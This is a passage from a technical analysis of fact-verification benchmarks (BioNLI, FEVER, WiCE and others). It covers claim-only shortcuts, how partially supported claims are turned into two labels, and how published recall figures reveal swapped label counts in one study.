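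Some later results probably include these duplicates. The claims that Roy Dipta and Ferraro print have no tags, and in their BioNLI set of 5,073 claims one label outnumbers the other by 3.57 to 1, almost the same ratio as in the original test set (3.56 to 1). Removing one swap from each pair would have lowered the ratio to about 2.56 to 1.

Duplicates give the swaps too much weight. Suppose a verifier catches 90% of swaps and 60% of other unsupported claims. Its recall on unsupported claims is 77% if the test set includes both copies of each swap and 72% if it includes only one. The duplicates could also change the ranking of two verifiers if one is better at catching swaps and the other at catching reversed directions.

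Removing the tags can also make a label wrong. The generated ABA sentence, for example, is labeled unsupported only because its tags differ from the original's. A user who removes the tags should therefore delete the duplicates and have someone reread the generated claims (the test set has only 123).

Verifiers not specifically trained on BioNLI catch far fewer of its altered claims than BioLinkBERT did. QwQ-32B caught 70% of them in Roy Dipta and Ferraro's test. It probably missed many of the swaps, since it had neither tags nor training examples to learn from. If it had caught 97% of the swaps, as BioLinkBERT did, it would have caught only about 36% of the other altered claims. On a balanced subset of 300 claims, OpenAI's o4-mini caught 75% of the unsupported claims with the MiniCheck prompt, but only 50% and 54% with two other prompts. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking*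 reports balanced accuracies between 61% and 69% for seven systems on a 300-claim subset. None of these is a current frontier model.

Such scores are hard to compare because "BioNLI" can mean several test sets. The original has 9,126 claims. *Me-LLaMA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists a test set of 6,308. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes BioNLI among eleven medical datasets screened by hand, with 3,222 of 49,147 entries removed across all eleven. Reports of BioNLI scores should state the number of claims of each type and whether the tags were present.

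### How to run a claim-only test

BioNLI's results without the abstract are an example of a claim-only baseline. The test is cheap, and the makers of a benchmark can run it before they release anything:

1. Divide the claims into training and test sets, keeping all versions of the same original claim together. Otherwise the model may recognise a test claim from its near-copy in the training set.
2. Train a model on the claims and labels without the passages, then train the same model with the passages.
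3. Compare the claim-only accuracy with the share of the most common label.
4. Calculate recall separately for each label and each kind of alteration. BioLinkBERT's claim-only recall ranged from 33% to 93%, which an average would hide.
5. List the words and phrases that occur much more often with one label than with the others.

A high claim-only score shows that shortcuts exist, but not that every verifier uses them, since a model that has the passage may reach the same verdict by reading it. A low score is good evidence against shortcuts only if the model was strong enough to find one and had enough training examples. BioNLI's training set, for instance, has just 165 freely generated sentences, so the low claim-only recall on that type may partly reflect too little training data.

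### Telltale wording in FEVER

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained the language model BERT on FEVER's claims alone, without the evidence. It labeled 61.7% of the development set correctly, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. The original FEVER system, by Thorne and colleagues, had reached only 52.1% using the sentences it retrieved.

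*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports a similar result for RoBERTa, which got 61.5% right with the claims alone and 88.9% with evidence. When claims labelled "not enough information" were removed, its accuracy was 79.1% with the claims alone and 92.2% with evidence, so evidence added only 13 points, compared with 27 when all three labels were included. A version of FEVER with only supported and refuted claims, which Roy Dipta and Ferraro apparently used, is therefore likely to have a high claim-only baseline.

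To find the cause, Schuster and colleagues looked for pairs of words that often occur in refuted claims. Simply ranking phrases by the share of their uses in refuted claims doesn't work well, because a phrase that occurs once, in a refuted claim, has a share of 100%. They used a measure called local mutual information, which also takes frequency into account. For a phrase w and a label l it is

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

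Here p(w, l) is the share of all phrase occurrences in the data that are phrase w with label l. p(l | w) is the share of the phrase's occurrences that have the label, and p(l) is the label's share overall. If the data contain a million phrase occurrences, 20% of them in refuted claims, a phrase that occurs 1,000 times, 83% of them in refuted claims, scores more than 700 times higher than a phrase that occurs only once, in a refuted claim.

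Most of the phrases at the top of the list are negative. The table shows how often some of them occur in refuted claims, with the share of refuted claims overall for comparison:

| Phrase | Refuted, training set | Refuted, development set |
|---|---|---|
| did not | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 88% | 96% |
| unable to | 88% | 95% |
| All claims | 20% | 33% |

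Phrases such as "failed to" come from the way annotators altered the claims. When they had to make a true sentence false, many added a negation, and they seldom had a reason to write a true negative sentence. Annotators followed the same instructions for the training and development sets, so a model that learns to reject claims containing "failed to" on the first will usually be right on the second as well, and an ordinary test set cannot reveal the problem.

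### Wording shortcuts and prior knowledge

A claim-only model can also be right because it learned the relevant fact in earlier training. If it learned that Magic Johnson played for the Lakers, it can reject a claim that he did not, however the claim is worded. Shortcuts based on the benchmark's wording fail when the claim is rephrased, but this prior knowledge still works. It fails when the fact is new or the passage contradicts what the model learned.

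Schuster and colleagues tried to separate the effect of wording from that of background knowledge using InferSent, an older kind of sentence classifier. One version started with GloVe word vectors, which carry some knowledge from a large body of text, and the other with random vectors. Given only the claims, the first got 57.3% right and the second 54.1%, compared with a baseline of 33.3%. The second version kept about 87% of the first's gain over the baseline, so most of that gain probably came from wording.

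That result applies to 2019 models trained on FEVER. A large language model that receives only a prompt has less opportunity than those models to learn that "failed to" means refuted, because it hasn't been trained on the benchmark's labels unless the benchmark was in its training data. But it can draw on far more facts about films, singers and drugs. A claim-only test of such a model should use a prompt without a passage, and the result will mostly measure knowledge and plausibility.

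The real conclusions in BioNLI come from public abstracts, which are likely to be in the training data of many language models, while the altered versions exist only in the benchmark. A model may therefore have been trained on the correct answers. This might be one reason QwQ-32B accepted more of the real conclusions when its prompt allowed previous knowledge, though the same prompt also made it accept more of the altered ones.

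Prior knowledge can also lower a score. *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* describes a test in which GPT-4o received the claim "Statins increase blood cholesterol" with no evidence. The correct label was "not enough information", but GPT-4o answered that the claim was refuted. The claim is false, since statins lower cholesterol, but the task was to judge it only on the evidence provided.

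### A test set that works against both

Schuster and colleagues also built a test set in which neither wording nor knowledge of the world gives the answer. They took a FEVER claim with its evidence and wrote a second pair that states a contrary fact. They then combined each claim with each piece of evidence. For a claim about the actor Tim Roth, this gives four pairs:

| | Evidence: Roth is an English actor | Evidence: Roth is an American actor |
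|---|---|---|
| Claim: Roth is an English actor | Supported | Refuted |
| Claim: Roth is an American actor | Refuted | Supported |

Each claim is supported once and refuted once. A verifier that ignores the evidence, even one that knows where Roth comes from, has to give the same answer both times, so it gets two of the four pairs right.

The full set has 956 pairs, built from 239 originals. Two people checked 285 of them and agreed with the labels 94% of the time. Models trained on FEVER were much less accurate on the new pairs than on the supported and refuted claims in the development set. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 58.3%, and the accuracy of NSMN, the leading system in FEVER's public competition, fell from 81.8% to 58.7%.

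These scores appear to leave out the original pairs. Schuster and colleagues had chosen originals that NSMN got right, so including them would raise its accuracy to about 69%. Leaving them out also lowers the score expected from a claim-only model. If such a model gets an original pair right, it must get the same claim wrong with the new evidence, and it gets one of the other two pairs right. It therefore scores 50% on all four pairs but only one out of three on the new ones. An accuracy of 58% is poor, but it suggests that the models made some use of the evidence.

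Better training methods recover only part of the loss. Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to training claims that pair a telltale phrase with an unexpected label, such as a supported claim containing "did not". This raised BERT's accuracy on the new pairs by 3.3 points, to 61.6%, but lowered it by 1.6 points on the development set. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) compares several methods that train a model alongside a weaker one, so that the main model learns more from examples the weaker one's shortcuts cannot solve. The highest score it lists on the symmetric set is 66.3%, from a model that scored 84.5% on the development set.

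### Giveaways in the passage

A claim-only test cannot find a shortcut in the evidence. SciFact has an obvious one when researchers give models only the sentences that annotators marked as evidence. Claims labeled "not enough information" have no marked sentences, so their passages are empty. According to *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, this is true of all 243 such claims in the training data. All four models that the study trained on SciFact got an F1 of 100% on this label.

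When the same models judged claims from HealthVer, where this label goes with relevant but inconclusive text, their F1 on the label fell to between 0.3% and 27.5%. In the opposite direction, Mistral-7B trained on 1,008 HealthVer claims reached 74.3% on SciFact. The study takes this as evidence that training on HealthVer teaches models real reasoning about evidence. It may, but the comparison is uneven because recognising an empty passage is much easier than recognising an inconclusive one.

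Benchmark builders can find this kind of shortcut by training a model on the passages without the claims, or just by comparing the average passage length for each label. In SciFact, using the cited paper's full abstract as the passage would remove the shortcut.

### Treating both labels alike

Most of these giveaways arise because benchmark makers treated supported and unsupported claims differently. In BioNLI, every supported claim is a scientist's own sentence, while every unsupported one is the output of a program. FEVER's annotators rewrote both true and false claims, but they used negations mainly for the false ones.

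A builder who uses a language model to write unsupported claims should therefore have the same model rewrite the supported ones, so that its style appears under both labels. Negative claims should also appear under both. If a passage refutes the claim that a drug lowers blood pressure, it may well support the claim that the drug does not lower it, and the benchmark can include both. Writing contrary evidence, as Schuster and colleagues did, protects better because it also keeps a verifier from benefiting from prior knowledge. It takes much more work, though, especially in biomedicine, where someone would have to rewrite an experiment's results while keeping the abstract consistent.

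## Turning partial support into a yes-or-no label

Most verifiers return one of two verdicts, but more than half of WiCE's claims fit neither because the cited page supports only part of the sentence. A yes-or-no benchmark has to give these claims one of the two labels or leave them out. Depending on that choice, the share of supported claims in the same development set ranges from 33% to 88%.

### How WiCE labels a claim

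Kamoi and colleagues had crowd workers judge subclaims rather than whole sentences. A worker who found a subclaim less than fully supported highlighted the words that lacked support. If the worker highlighted every word, the subclaim counted as not supported. Otherwise, it counted as partially supported. Five workers judged each subclaim in the development and test sets, and the subclaim received the majority label. If two workers chose "partially supported" and two chose "not supported", the subclaim was labeled partially supported. For any other split without a majority, Kamoi and colleagues dropped the whole claim, which removed 12.5% of the development claims.

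A simple rule then gives the label for the claim:

- It is supported if every subclaim is supported.
- It is not supported if every subclaim is not supported.
- It is partially supported in all other cases.

The third case includes claims with very different amounts of support. A claim with six subclaims falls under it whether a single word lacks support or five of the six subclaims have none.

The border between "partially supported" and "not supported" can also be unclear. Suppose a page mentions a singer but not where she was born. One worker might highlight every word of the subclaim that she was born in Leeds as unsupported, while another leaves out her name because the page does mention her. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification* that partial support is hard to define precisely and that WiCE's makers did not clearly define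 it. "Supported" is easier to separate from the other two labels, since any gap in the evidence rules it out.

These are the shares in the development set, in percent:

| | Supported | Partially supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 33.0 | 54.7 | 12.3 |
| Subclaims | 55.8 | 18.2 | 25.9 |

### Four conversions of the same data

There are three ways to get two labels from the claims, and a fourth is to score the subclaims instead:

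| Conversion | Items | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Claims, partial counted as unsupported (strict) | 349 | 33% |
| Claims, partial counted as supported (lenient) | 349 | 88% |
| Claims, partial left out | 158 | 73% |
| Subclaims, partial counted as unsupported | 949 | 56% |

The third figure is 33.0 / (33.0 + 12.3), since only the fully supported and the fully unsupported claims remain.

The conversion can change a score a great deal. Under the strict rule, T5-3B trained on the ANLI dataset had an F1 of 64.3 on WiCE's claims and 83.4 on its subclaims. Much of this gain could come from the larger share of supported items among the subclaims, since the F1 of a program that always answers "supported" rises even more, from 49.6 to 71.6. The subclaims may well be easier too.

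The claim figures can't be calculated from the subclaim figures either. If each of a claim's three subclaims had an independent 55.8% chance of being supported, all three would be supported 0.558³ = 17% of the time, but the actual share is 33%. The development claims average 2.7 subclaims, which raises the expected share only to about 20%, or at most 26% if every claim had either two subclaims or six. The gap is proportionally wider for claims with no support. Three independent subclaims would all be unsupported 0.259³ = 1.7% of the time, compared with an actual 12.3%.

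These gaps show how strongly subclaims from the same sentence tend to share a label. They also share a cited page, so if that page is about something else, they all fail. This makes 949 subclaims a smaller test than 949 unrelated claims. A sentence with six subclaims also counts three times as much as one with two.

### Which conversion suits which use

The strict rule is the natural choice for checking citations, because a reader who sees a source after a sentence will assume it covers the whole sentence. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines and told them to follow each claim with an exact quote from the guideline. A judge model then decided how much of the claim the quote supported. In one case, the claim was that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from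 the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quote covered the dose and the purpose but not the 12th-week start.

Some of their results, as a percentage of the claims that came with an exact quote:

| Model | Fully supported | At least partially supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 79.0 | 99.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 38.2 | 92.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.8 | 99.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.8 | 99.4 |

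The lenient rule barely separates the models, since 11 of the 14 score above 98%. The strict rule separates them well, but it puts Claude Opus 5 level with GLM-4.7-Flash, even though GLM-4.7-Flash was far more likely to attach a quote that supported nothing in the claim. Both columns are therefore useful for choosing between those two models.

Detecting hallucinations, meaning details that a model made up, also calls for the strict rule, since one invented date in an otherwise correct sentence is still a hallucination. But the test needs to check claims against everything the model had in front of it, not just the passage it quoted. Zhang and colleagues had a model look for the missing support in the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, and the share of all of Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37% to 85%. Most of its partially supported claims were therefore not made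 up but had quotes that were too short. A strict label based on the quote alone is right for testing whether a reader can check the claim on the spot.

The lenient rule makes sense for finding citations that are wrong. A Wikipedia editor with limited time would probably rather start with pages that support nothing in the sentence. On WiCE's development set, a perfect verifier would flag 12% of claims under the lenient rule and 67% under the strict one. The lenient rule also suits a search system, which should keep a page that supports part of a claim and continue searching for support for the rest.

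Leaving out the partially supported claims is the hardest choice to defend. It gives cleaner labels, which may help in a first test of whether a verifier works at all. But it discards 191 of the 349 development claims, and these are probably the most difficult ones, which users of the verifier can't leave out.

None of the two-label versions is very useful for giving feedback to a writer. In WiCE's partially supported subclaims, about a quarter of the words lack support on average, and the writer needs to know which ones. A three-way label for each subclaim, with the unsupported words highlighted, would show this. Where a single number is necessary, partial support can count as a value between supported and unsupported. Kamoi and colleagues did this when ranking evidence sentences, adding half the probability of "partially supported" to the probability of "supported". The half is only a convention,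 because a partially supported claim can be almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong.

### Unsupported or refuted

Published results on WiCE usually use the strict rule, which counts anything short of full support as unsupported. Kamoi and colleagues used it for their own yes-or-no scores, although they trained their models on all three labels. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, applied it to WiCE and several other sets in their LLM-AggreFact collection. Roy Dipta and Ferraro follow both. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) also uses the rule and adds an instruction to check every piece of information in the claim.

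Roy Dipta and Ferraro call the merged label "Refuted". The name had no effect on the verdicts, because they prompted the models to answer "SUPPORTED" or "NOT_SUPPORTED", but it can mislead readers. A recall of 85% on "refuted" claims sounds like skill at spotting contradictions, which WiCE can't measure. Its workers had no label for a contradiction, so a subclaim that the page contradicts gets the same label as one that the page never mentions.

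Contradictions may be rare in this kind of data, which is the reason Tang and colleagues give for not labeling them separately. In the medical answers of Zhang and colleagues, the judge found two contradictions among 7,049 claims with quotes.

A label's name matters more when a system acts on the label. In *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking*, a verifier estimates the probability that a passage supports each fact in a claim. The system labels a fact "Refuted" if the probability is 0.25 or lower, and searches the web only if the probability is between 0.25 and 0.80. But the probability can also be low because the passage doesn't address the fact. The system could then label the fact "Refuted" without running a search that might have settled it. A second model, which sees the claim and the passage, gives the final verdict and may correct some of these errors.

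A benchmark meant to test for contradictions needs a label for them from the start. *Self-Checker* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) includes one in BingCheck, a set of 3,840 claims from a chatbot's answers. A claim is labelled refuted if any evidence sentence contradicts it, even if others support it. Otherwise it is labelled supported, partially supported or not supported. A claim that is half right and half contradicted is therefore refuted in BingCheck, but would be partially supported in WiCE. Merging BingCheck's three labels other than "refuted" would give a test for contradiction, which WiCE's labels don't allow. Merging all but "supported" would give the strict rule, which both benchmarks allow.

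### How well verifiers reject partially supported claims

Under the strict rule, a verifier's unsupported recall is an average over two quite different groups. In WiCE's development set, 82% of the unsupported claims are partially supported (54.7 / 67.0) and 18% are not supported at all, so

unsupported recall = 0.82 × recall on partially supported claims + 0.18 × recall on claims with no support

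Here recall means the share that the verifier calls unsupported. With one of Roy Dipta and Ferraro's prompts, OpenAI's o4-mini had an unsupported recall of 63.6% on WiCE. They don't report the two groups separately, but the equation sets limits. If o4-mini rejected every claim with no support, it rejected 55% of the partially supported ones. If it rejected none of them, it rejected 78%. (This applies the development shares to the test set, where the mix may be slightly different.)

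The upper limit is unrealistic, because a verifier that accepts every unsupported claim is unlikely to be good at catching partially supported ones. If o4-mini was at least as accurate on unsupported claims as on partially supported ones, the range narrows to 55–64%, which means it accepted 36–45% of the partially supported claims.

With the MiniCheck prompt, the same model had an unsupported recall of 85.0%. Under the same assumption, its recall on partially supported claims was between 82% and 85%, so it accepted only 15% to 18% of them. Of the two prompts, only MiniCheck's includes the strict rule. Without that rule in the prompt, o4-mini was probably following something closer to the lenient rule. A benchmark that applies the strict rule should therefore include it in the prompt. Otherwise the score partly depends on how a model interprets "supported".

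Li, Chen and colleagues are among the few to publish recall for the original labels. They gave PaLM-2, a Google model from 2023, items from WiCE's test set and asked for one of the three labels. The last column is calculated from their precision and recall figures:

| Label | Items | Given the correct label | Not accepted as fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 1,139 | 79.0% | – |
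| Partially supported | 322 | 61.2% | 66–70% |
| Not supported | 794 | 86.6% | 98–100% |

The ranges come from error counts. PaLM-2 wrongly labeled about 110 items as fully supported. It mislabeled 125 partially supported items and could have labeled at most 29 of those "not supported", so at least 96 of the 110 were partially supported.

Nearly all of the wrongly accepted items were partially supported, even though more than twice as many items had no support. The contrast is probably sharper than it would be in practice. Li, Chen and colleagues used the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence, not whole pages, and made the items with no support by pairing claims with one to three random unmarked sentences, so those items should be easy to reject.

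If the last two labels are merged, PaLM-2's unsupported recall is 90%. That figure depends on this set's mix, in which only 29% of the unsupported items are partially supported. With the mix in WiCE's development claims, the same recall on each original label would give a merged recall between 72% and 75%. A verifier's unsupported recall can therefore fall by more than 15 points even if its recall on each original label stays the same. Publishing recall for each original label avoids this problem and requires no new labeling if the labels are still in the data.

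Li, Peng and colleagues saw the same kind of error in their own system, which runs on GPT-3.5. One claim was that two brothers from Pakistan released the Brain computer virus on 19 January 1986. The evidence named the brothers and the year but gave no day, and the system accepted the claim anyway.

### Merged labels in other benchmarks

Even datasets without a label for partial support may need their labels merged. ANLI uses "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", and Tang and colleagues applied the strict rule when they trained their verifiers on it, counting both "neutral" and "contradiction" as unsupported. Little is lost if the verifier is only used to check whether a claim has support. However, it never learns to distinguish evidence that contradicts a claim from evidence that doesn't settle it, so its verdicts can't be converted back into three labels later.

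PubMedQA contains questions about biomedical abstracts, answered yes, no or maybe. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* rewrites 1,000 of the questions as claims and turns these answers into supported, refuted and not enough information, respectively. "Maybe" is a doubtful match for "not enough information", because an abstract can contain plenty of information and still only partially support a claim. If a treatment worked in younger patients but not in older ones, "maybe" is a sensible answer to whether it works, but the claim that it works is closer to partially supported. A verifier that gave this verdict in a three-label test would have no correct option. The strict rule avoids this problem because it turns both "maybe" and "no" into unsupported.

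The same paper also uses CLIMATE-FEVER, which pairs 1,535 claims about the climate with five Wikipedia sentences each, and scores only the claims labeled supported or refuted. It excludes claims without enough information and those labeled "disputed", for which some sentences support the claim and others refute it. Disputed claims differ from WiCE's partially supported ones because the evidence can conflict on the whole claim, not just one part of it. Calling them unsupported would be reasonable if support requires all the evidence to agree, but calling them refuted would ignore the sentences that support them. Excluding them avoids this decision, but the resulting score doesn't measure how a verifier handles conflicting evidence.

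## Checking a benchmark's label counts

Label counts usually appear in a small table near the end of a paper, and they can be wrong. In the August 2025 study by Roy Dipta and Ferraro, the supported and refuted counts appear to be swapped for WiCE and BioNLI. A reader can see this from the scores in the same paper, without downloading any data.

### The study and its table

Roy Dipta and Ferraro asked whether verifiers become more accurate, and less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, when they work through questions about a claim. In one of their examples, the claim is that a Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928. The question "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?" assumes that there were Oscars that year, but the first ceremony was in 1929. In their method, a language model therefore writes questions from the claim and the evidence, then rewrites them so that they assume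 nothing. A verifier then reads the claim, the evidence and the rewritten questions.

They compared this method with a verifier given no questions and one given the original questions, each under three prompts. QwQ-32B ran on every dataset. Qwen3-32B, another open-weight model, ran on FEVER and the large BioNLI set. The more expensive o4-mini ran only on WiCE and 300 BioNLI claims, half of them supported.

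The benefit depended heavily on the prompt. On the large BioNLI set, the rewritten questions raised QwQ-32B's balanced accuracy from 72.3% to 77.7% with the prompt that allows previous knowledge, but only from 77.6% to 78.3% with the MiniCheck prompt. On WiCE, rewriting the questions lowered QwQ-32B's balanced accuracy from 78.2% to 76.4% with the first prompt. On FEVER, the questions made almost no difference, probably because its claims are too short to break down further.

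The study lists these label counts:

| Dataset | Items | Supported | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 358 | 247 | 111 |
| BioNLI | 5,073 | 3,962 | 1,111 |
| BioNLI-300 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| FEVER | 6,605 | 3,305 | 3,300 |

The first check is to add up the columns, which catches typing errors. For example, Bastan and colleagues write in the introduction to the BioNLI paper that the dataset has 26,907 unsupported claims, but the splits in their table add up to 26,970. All four rows above add up correctly, but that doesn't rule out exchanged columns, which leave the total the same.

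### Recovering class sizes from recalls

Recall is a whole number of correct verdicts divided by the number of items with that label. A label with 111 items therefore allows only 112 different recalls, from 0/111 to 111/111, and any other published recall must come from a different item count. A suspected count can be tested by multiplying the published recall by it, rounding to the nearest whole number, and dividing by the count again. If the result differs from the published recall, the count is wrong.

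The next table does this for o4-mini's recalls on WiCE without questions. The last two columns give the nearest recall that each class size allows:

| Label | Published recall | Nearest with 111 items | Nearest with 247 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 91.89% | 102/111 = 91.89% | 227/247 = 91.90% |
| Supported | 94.59% | 105/111 = 94.59% | 234/247 = 94.74% |
| Supported | 82.88% | 92/111 = 82.88% | 205/247 = 83.00% |
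| Refuted | 66.80% | 74/111 = 66.67% | 165/247 = 66.80% |
| Refuted | 63.56% | 71/111 = 63.96% | 157/247 = 63.56% |
| Refuted | 85.02% | 94/111 = 84.68% | 210/247 = 85.02% |

Of the two class sizes, all three supported recalls fit only 111, and the refuted recalls fit only 247. The first row only narrowly distinguishes the two sizes, so it is better to test several recalls.

The method also works without a suspected class size, as long as the total is known. Of all class sizes from 1 to 357, only 111, 222 and 333 can produce the three recalls for supported claims. Sizes of 222 and 333 would leave 136 and 25 refuted claims, and neither can produce a recall of 66.80%, so there are 111 supported claims and 247 refuted ones.

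When a published recall is the mean of two runs, the class size to test is doubled, because the mean number of correct verdicts may not be a whole number. Roy Dipta and Ferraro ran o4-mini twice and published the mean. On BioNLI-300, one recall for refuted claims is 54.33%, or 81.5 correct verdicts out of 150, which is the mean of one run with 81 and one with 82. On WiCE the two runs had the same recalls, so the table above needs no adjustment.

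The check gets weaker as classes grow, because more percentages correspond to a whole number of correct answers. A random percentage with two decimals has about a 1% chance of fitting a class of 111, an 11% chance of fitting one of 1,111 and a 40% chance of fitting one of 3,962. On BioNLI, QwQ-32B with the rewritten questions had a supported recall of 87.04% in both runs under one prompt. This fits 967 correct out of 1,111, but a class of 3,962 can give only 87.03% or 87.05%, not 87.04%. This suggests that the label counts were swapped here too, but one match is weak evidence.

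The standard deviations are more convincing. With two runs, the standard deviation (dividing by the number of runs) is half the difference between the two recalls. In a class of 1,111, one verdict changes recall by 0.09 percentage points, so the standard deviation can only be a multiple of about 0.045, which gives rounded values of 0.00, 0.05, 0.09, 0.14, 0.18 and so on. All 18 standard deviations that the study reports for supported recall on BioNLI are possible in a class of that size, but 16 of the 18 for refuted recall are not, including 0.03, 0.06 and 0.11.

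So far this shows only that the recalls labelled "supported" belong to the smaller class. The headings could be wrong in either the count table or the recall tables, and deciding which requires another source. *MiniCheck* lists 69% of WiCE's 358 test claims as unsupported, which matches a count of 247, not 111. The original BioNLI test split from Bastan and colleagues has 2,000 supported claims out of 9,126, or 22%, and 1,111 out of 5,073 is also 22%. The recall headings are therefore right, and the counts are swapped. In this study, WiCE has 111 supported and 247 unsupported claims, and BioNLI has 1,111 supported and 3,962 unsupported.

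The FEVER row is correct. Its two classes differ by only five claims, but the reported recalls are precise enough to tell them apart. A supported recall of 95.40% is 3,153 out of 3,305, and the closest possible value with 3,300 claims is 95.39%. A refuted recall of 96.33% is 3,179 out of 3,300, and the closest possible value with 3,305 claims is 96.34%. A wrong heading would have affected every row, so the cause was more likely specific to WiCE and BioNLI, perhaps a script that read their numeric label codes the wrong way round. Swapping the two counts in BioNLI-300 would be undetectable and harmless because its classes are the same size.

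The mistake does not affect the study's balanced accuracies, which depend only on the recalls, but anyone who calculates plain accuracy from the printed counts will get a wrong figure.

### Recovering the label balance from precision and recall

Many papers round their scores too heavily for the first check. If they also report precision, a second check gives the share of supported claims without needing the number of items. Four quantities are involved:

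- s is the share of claims that are supported.
- r is the supported recall.
- u is the unsupported (or refuted) recall.
- p is the precision of "supported" verdicts, meaning the share of those verdicts that are correct.

Correct "supported" verdicts make up s × r of all items, and wrong ones make up (1 − s) × (1 − u). Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two:

p = s × r / (s × r + (1 − s) × (1 − u))

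Solving for the ratio of supported to unsupported claims gives

s / (1 − s) = p × (1 − u) / (r × (1 − p))

If a verifier has 90% recall on supported claims and 70% on unsupported ones, and half of its "supported" verdicts are correct, the ratio of supported to unsupported claims is 0.5 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.5) = 1/3. This means 25% of the claims are supported.

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, report the necessary figures for five models. Their main subject is how irrelevant text around the evidence affects verdicts, but they also tested the models on the claims alone. These are the claim-only results for CLIMATE-FEVER, with the supported share that each row implies:

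| Model | Supported precision | Supported recall | Refuted recall | Implied share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 28% |

The five rows give consistent results even though the models behave quite differently. Rounding in the published scores could move the result anywhere from 26% to 30%, but not much further.

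The dataset's own paper, *CLIMATE-FEVER* (Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2020), reports the opposite balance, with 655 supported and 253 refuted claims. Of the claims with one of these labels, 72% are supported. It would have been hard to guess which label is more common, because Diggelmann and colleagues collected equal numbers of claims from scientifically informed sources and from climate sceptics. The imbalance appeared only after they had selected the verifiable claims and labelled them against Wikipedia.

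The two labels therefore seem to be swapped in the results of Bernardelle and colleagues. The accuracies are probably still right. If the correct answers had been reversed but the models' verdicts had not, an accurate model would have scored below 50%, but these models scored between 72% and 83%. The swap does affect the results for each label. As reported, Llama-3.1-70B identifies 91% of refuted claims and 63% of supported ones. With the labels corrected, it identifies 91% of supported claims but only 63% of refuted ones, so it misses 37% of refuted claims rather than 9%.

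The formula assumes that a verifier gives one of two verdicts on every item, so the implied share can be wrong if some answers are unreadable and count as errors. For HOVER, another dataset in the same study, the scores of four of the models imply that 41% to 42% of claims are supported, but Llama-3.1-70B's scores imply 49%. Rounding is too small to explain the gap. Llama-3.1-70B may have given answers that fit neither label, or its scores may come from a different set of claims.

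When a paper reports accuracy but not precision, a simpler formula gives s. Accuracy a is s × r + (1 − s) × u, so s = (a − u) / (r − u). Llama-3.1-70B had an accuracy of 0.83 on CLIMATE-FEVER, so s = (0.83 − 0.91) / (0.63 − 0.91) = 29%. The formula is unreliable when the two recalls are close, because small rounding errors then have a large effect on the result. For Qwen2.5-7B, whose recalls are six points apart, it gives 33%.

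### Which version of the dataset

Correcting the labels does not explain why the BioNLI set has 5,073 items when the original test split has 9,126. Roy Dipta and Ferraro call their set "BioNLI-FULL" and give no reason for the difference. The label balance suggests that the items came from the test split. A random sample of 5,073 items from that split would contain about 1,112 supported claims, and the set contains 1,111. A sample of the same size from the development split would contain about 1,062, and would be less likely to reach 1,111 by chance. Roy Dipta and Ferraro also used the validation data to refine two of their prompts, so they had a good reason to test on other data.

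The set is therefore most likely part of the test split, but it is unclear how or why the rest was left out. The set could be a random sample, the first part of a file, or what remained after a filter removed whole groups of claims along with their altered versions. Limited access may be one reason, since Stony Brook NLP shares the test set only on request.

"The BioNLI development set" is ambiguous because the official files contain two versions. One goes with the full training data and has 3,000 original conclusions, and the other goes with the balanced training data and has 2,453. According to Bastan and colleagues, the smaller version has 625 claims with a swapped number and the larger has only 543, so the smaller is not a subset of the larger.

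The FEVER row is easier to trace. In the original FEVER paper, the development and test splits each have 3,333 supported and 3,333 refuted claims. The 6,605 claims here are 61 fewer, with 28 supported and 33 refuted claims missing. Reaching this total from the larger competition splits would require removing many more claims. Roy Dipta and Ferraro describe their data as the FEVER test set, so the original test split is the most likely source, although the original development split fits the counts equally well. Some claims may have been dropped because their evidence pages failed to load, but this is a guess.

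The study's table also cites the CLIMATE-FEVER paper as the source of its FEVER data, which can't be right because CLIMATE-FEVER has only 1,535 claims. A reader with the original files could settle the question by checking which split contains the study's example of a test claim, "Hearts is a musical composition by Minogue".

Small differences like these are common. Bernardelle and colleagues have 907 CLIMATE-FEVER claims, while the dataset's own counts add up to 908. One missing claim hardly matters, but 4,053 might, especially if the cut removed more of the difficult alterations than the easy ones. Researchers can prevent the problem by publishing each test item's identifier, its label and the verifier's verdict. Others can then recount the labels and compare two verifiers on the items both were tested on.

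## Choosing a score when labels are unbalanced

If a verifier's accuracy on each label stays the same, swapping the number of claims under two labels does not change its balanced accuracy. The swap can change plain accuracy by more than 20 points, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two verifiers. Precision, macro F1 and the Matthews correlation also depend on the share of supported claims, though not to the same degree.

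### How label balance changes accuracy

With s as the share of supported claims, accuracy is a weighted mean of the two recalls:

accuracy = s × supported recall + (1 − s) × unsupported recall

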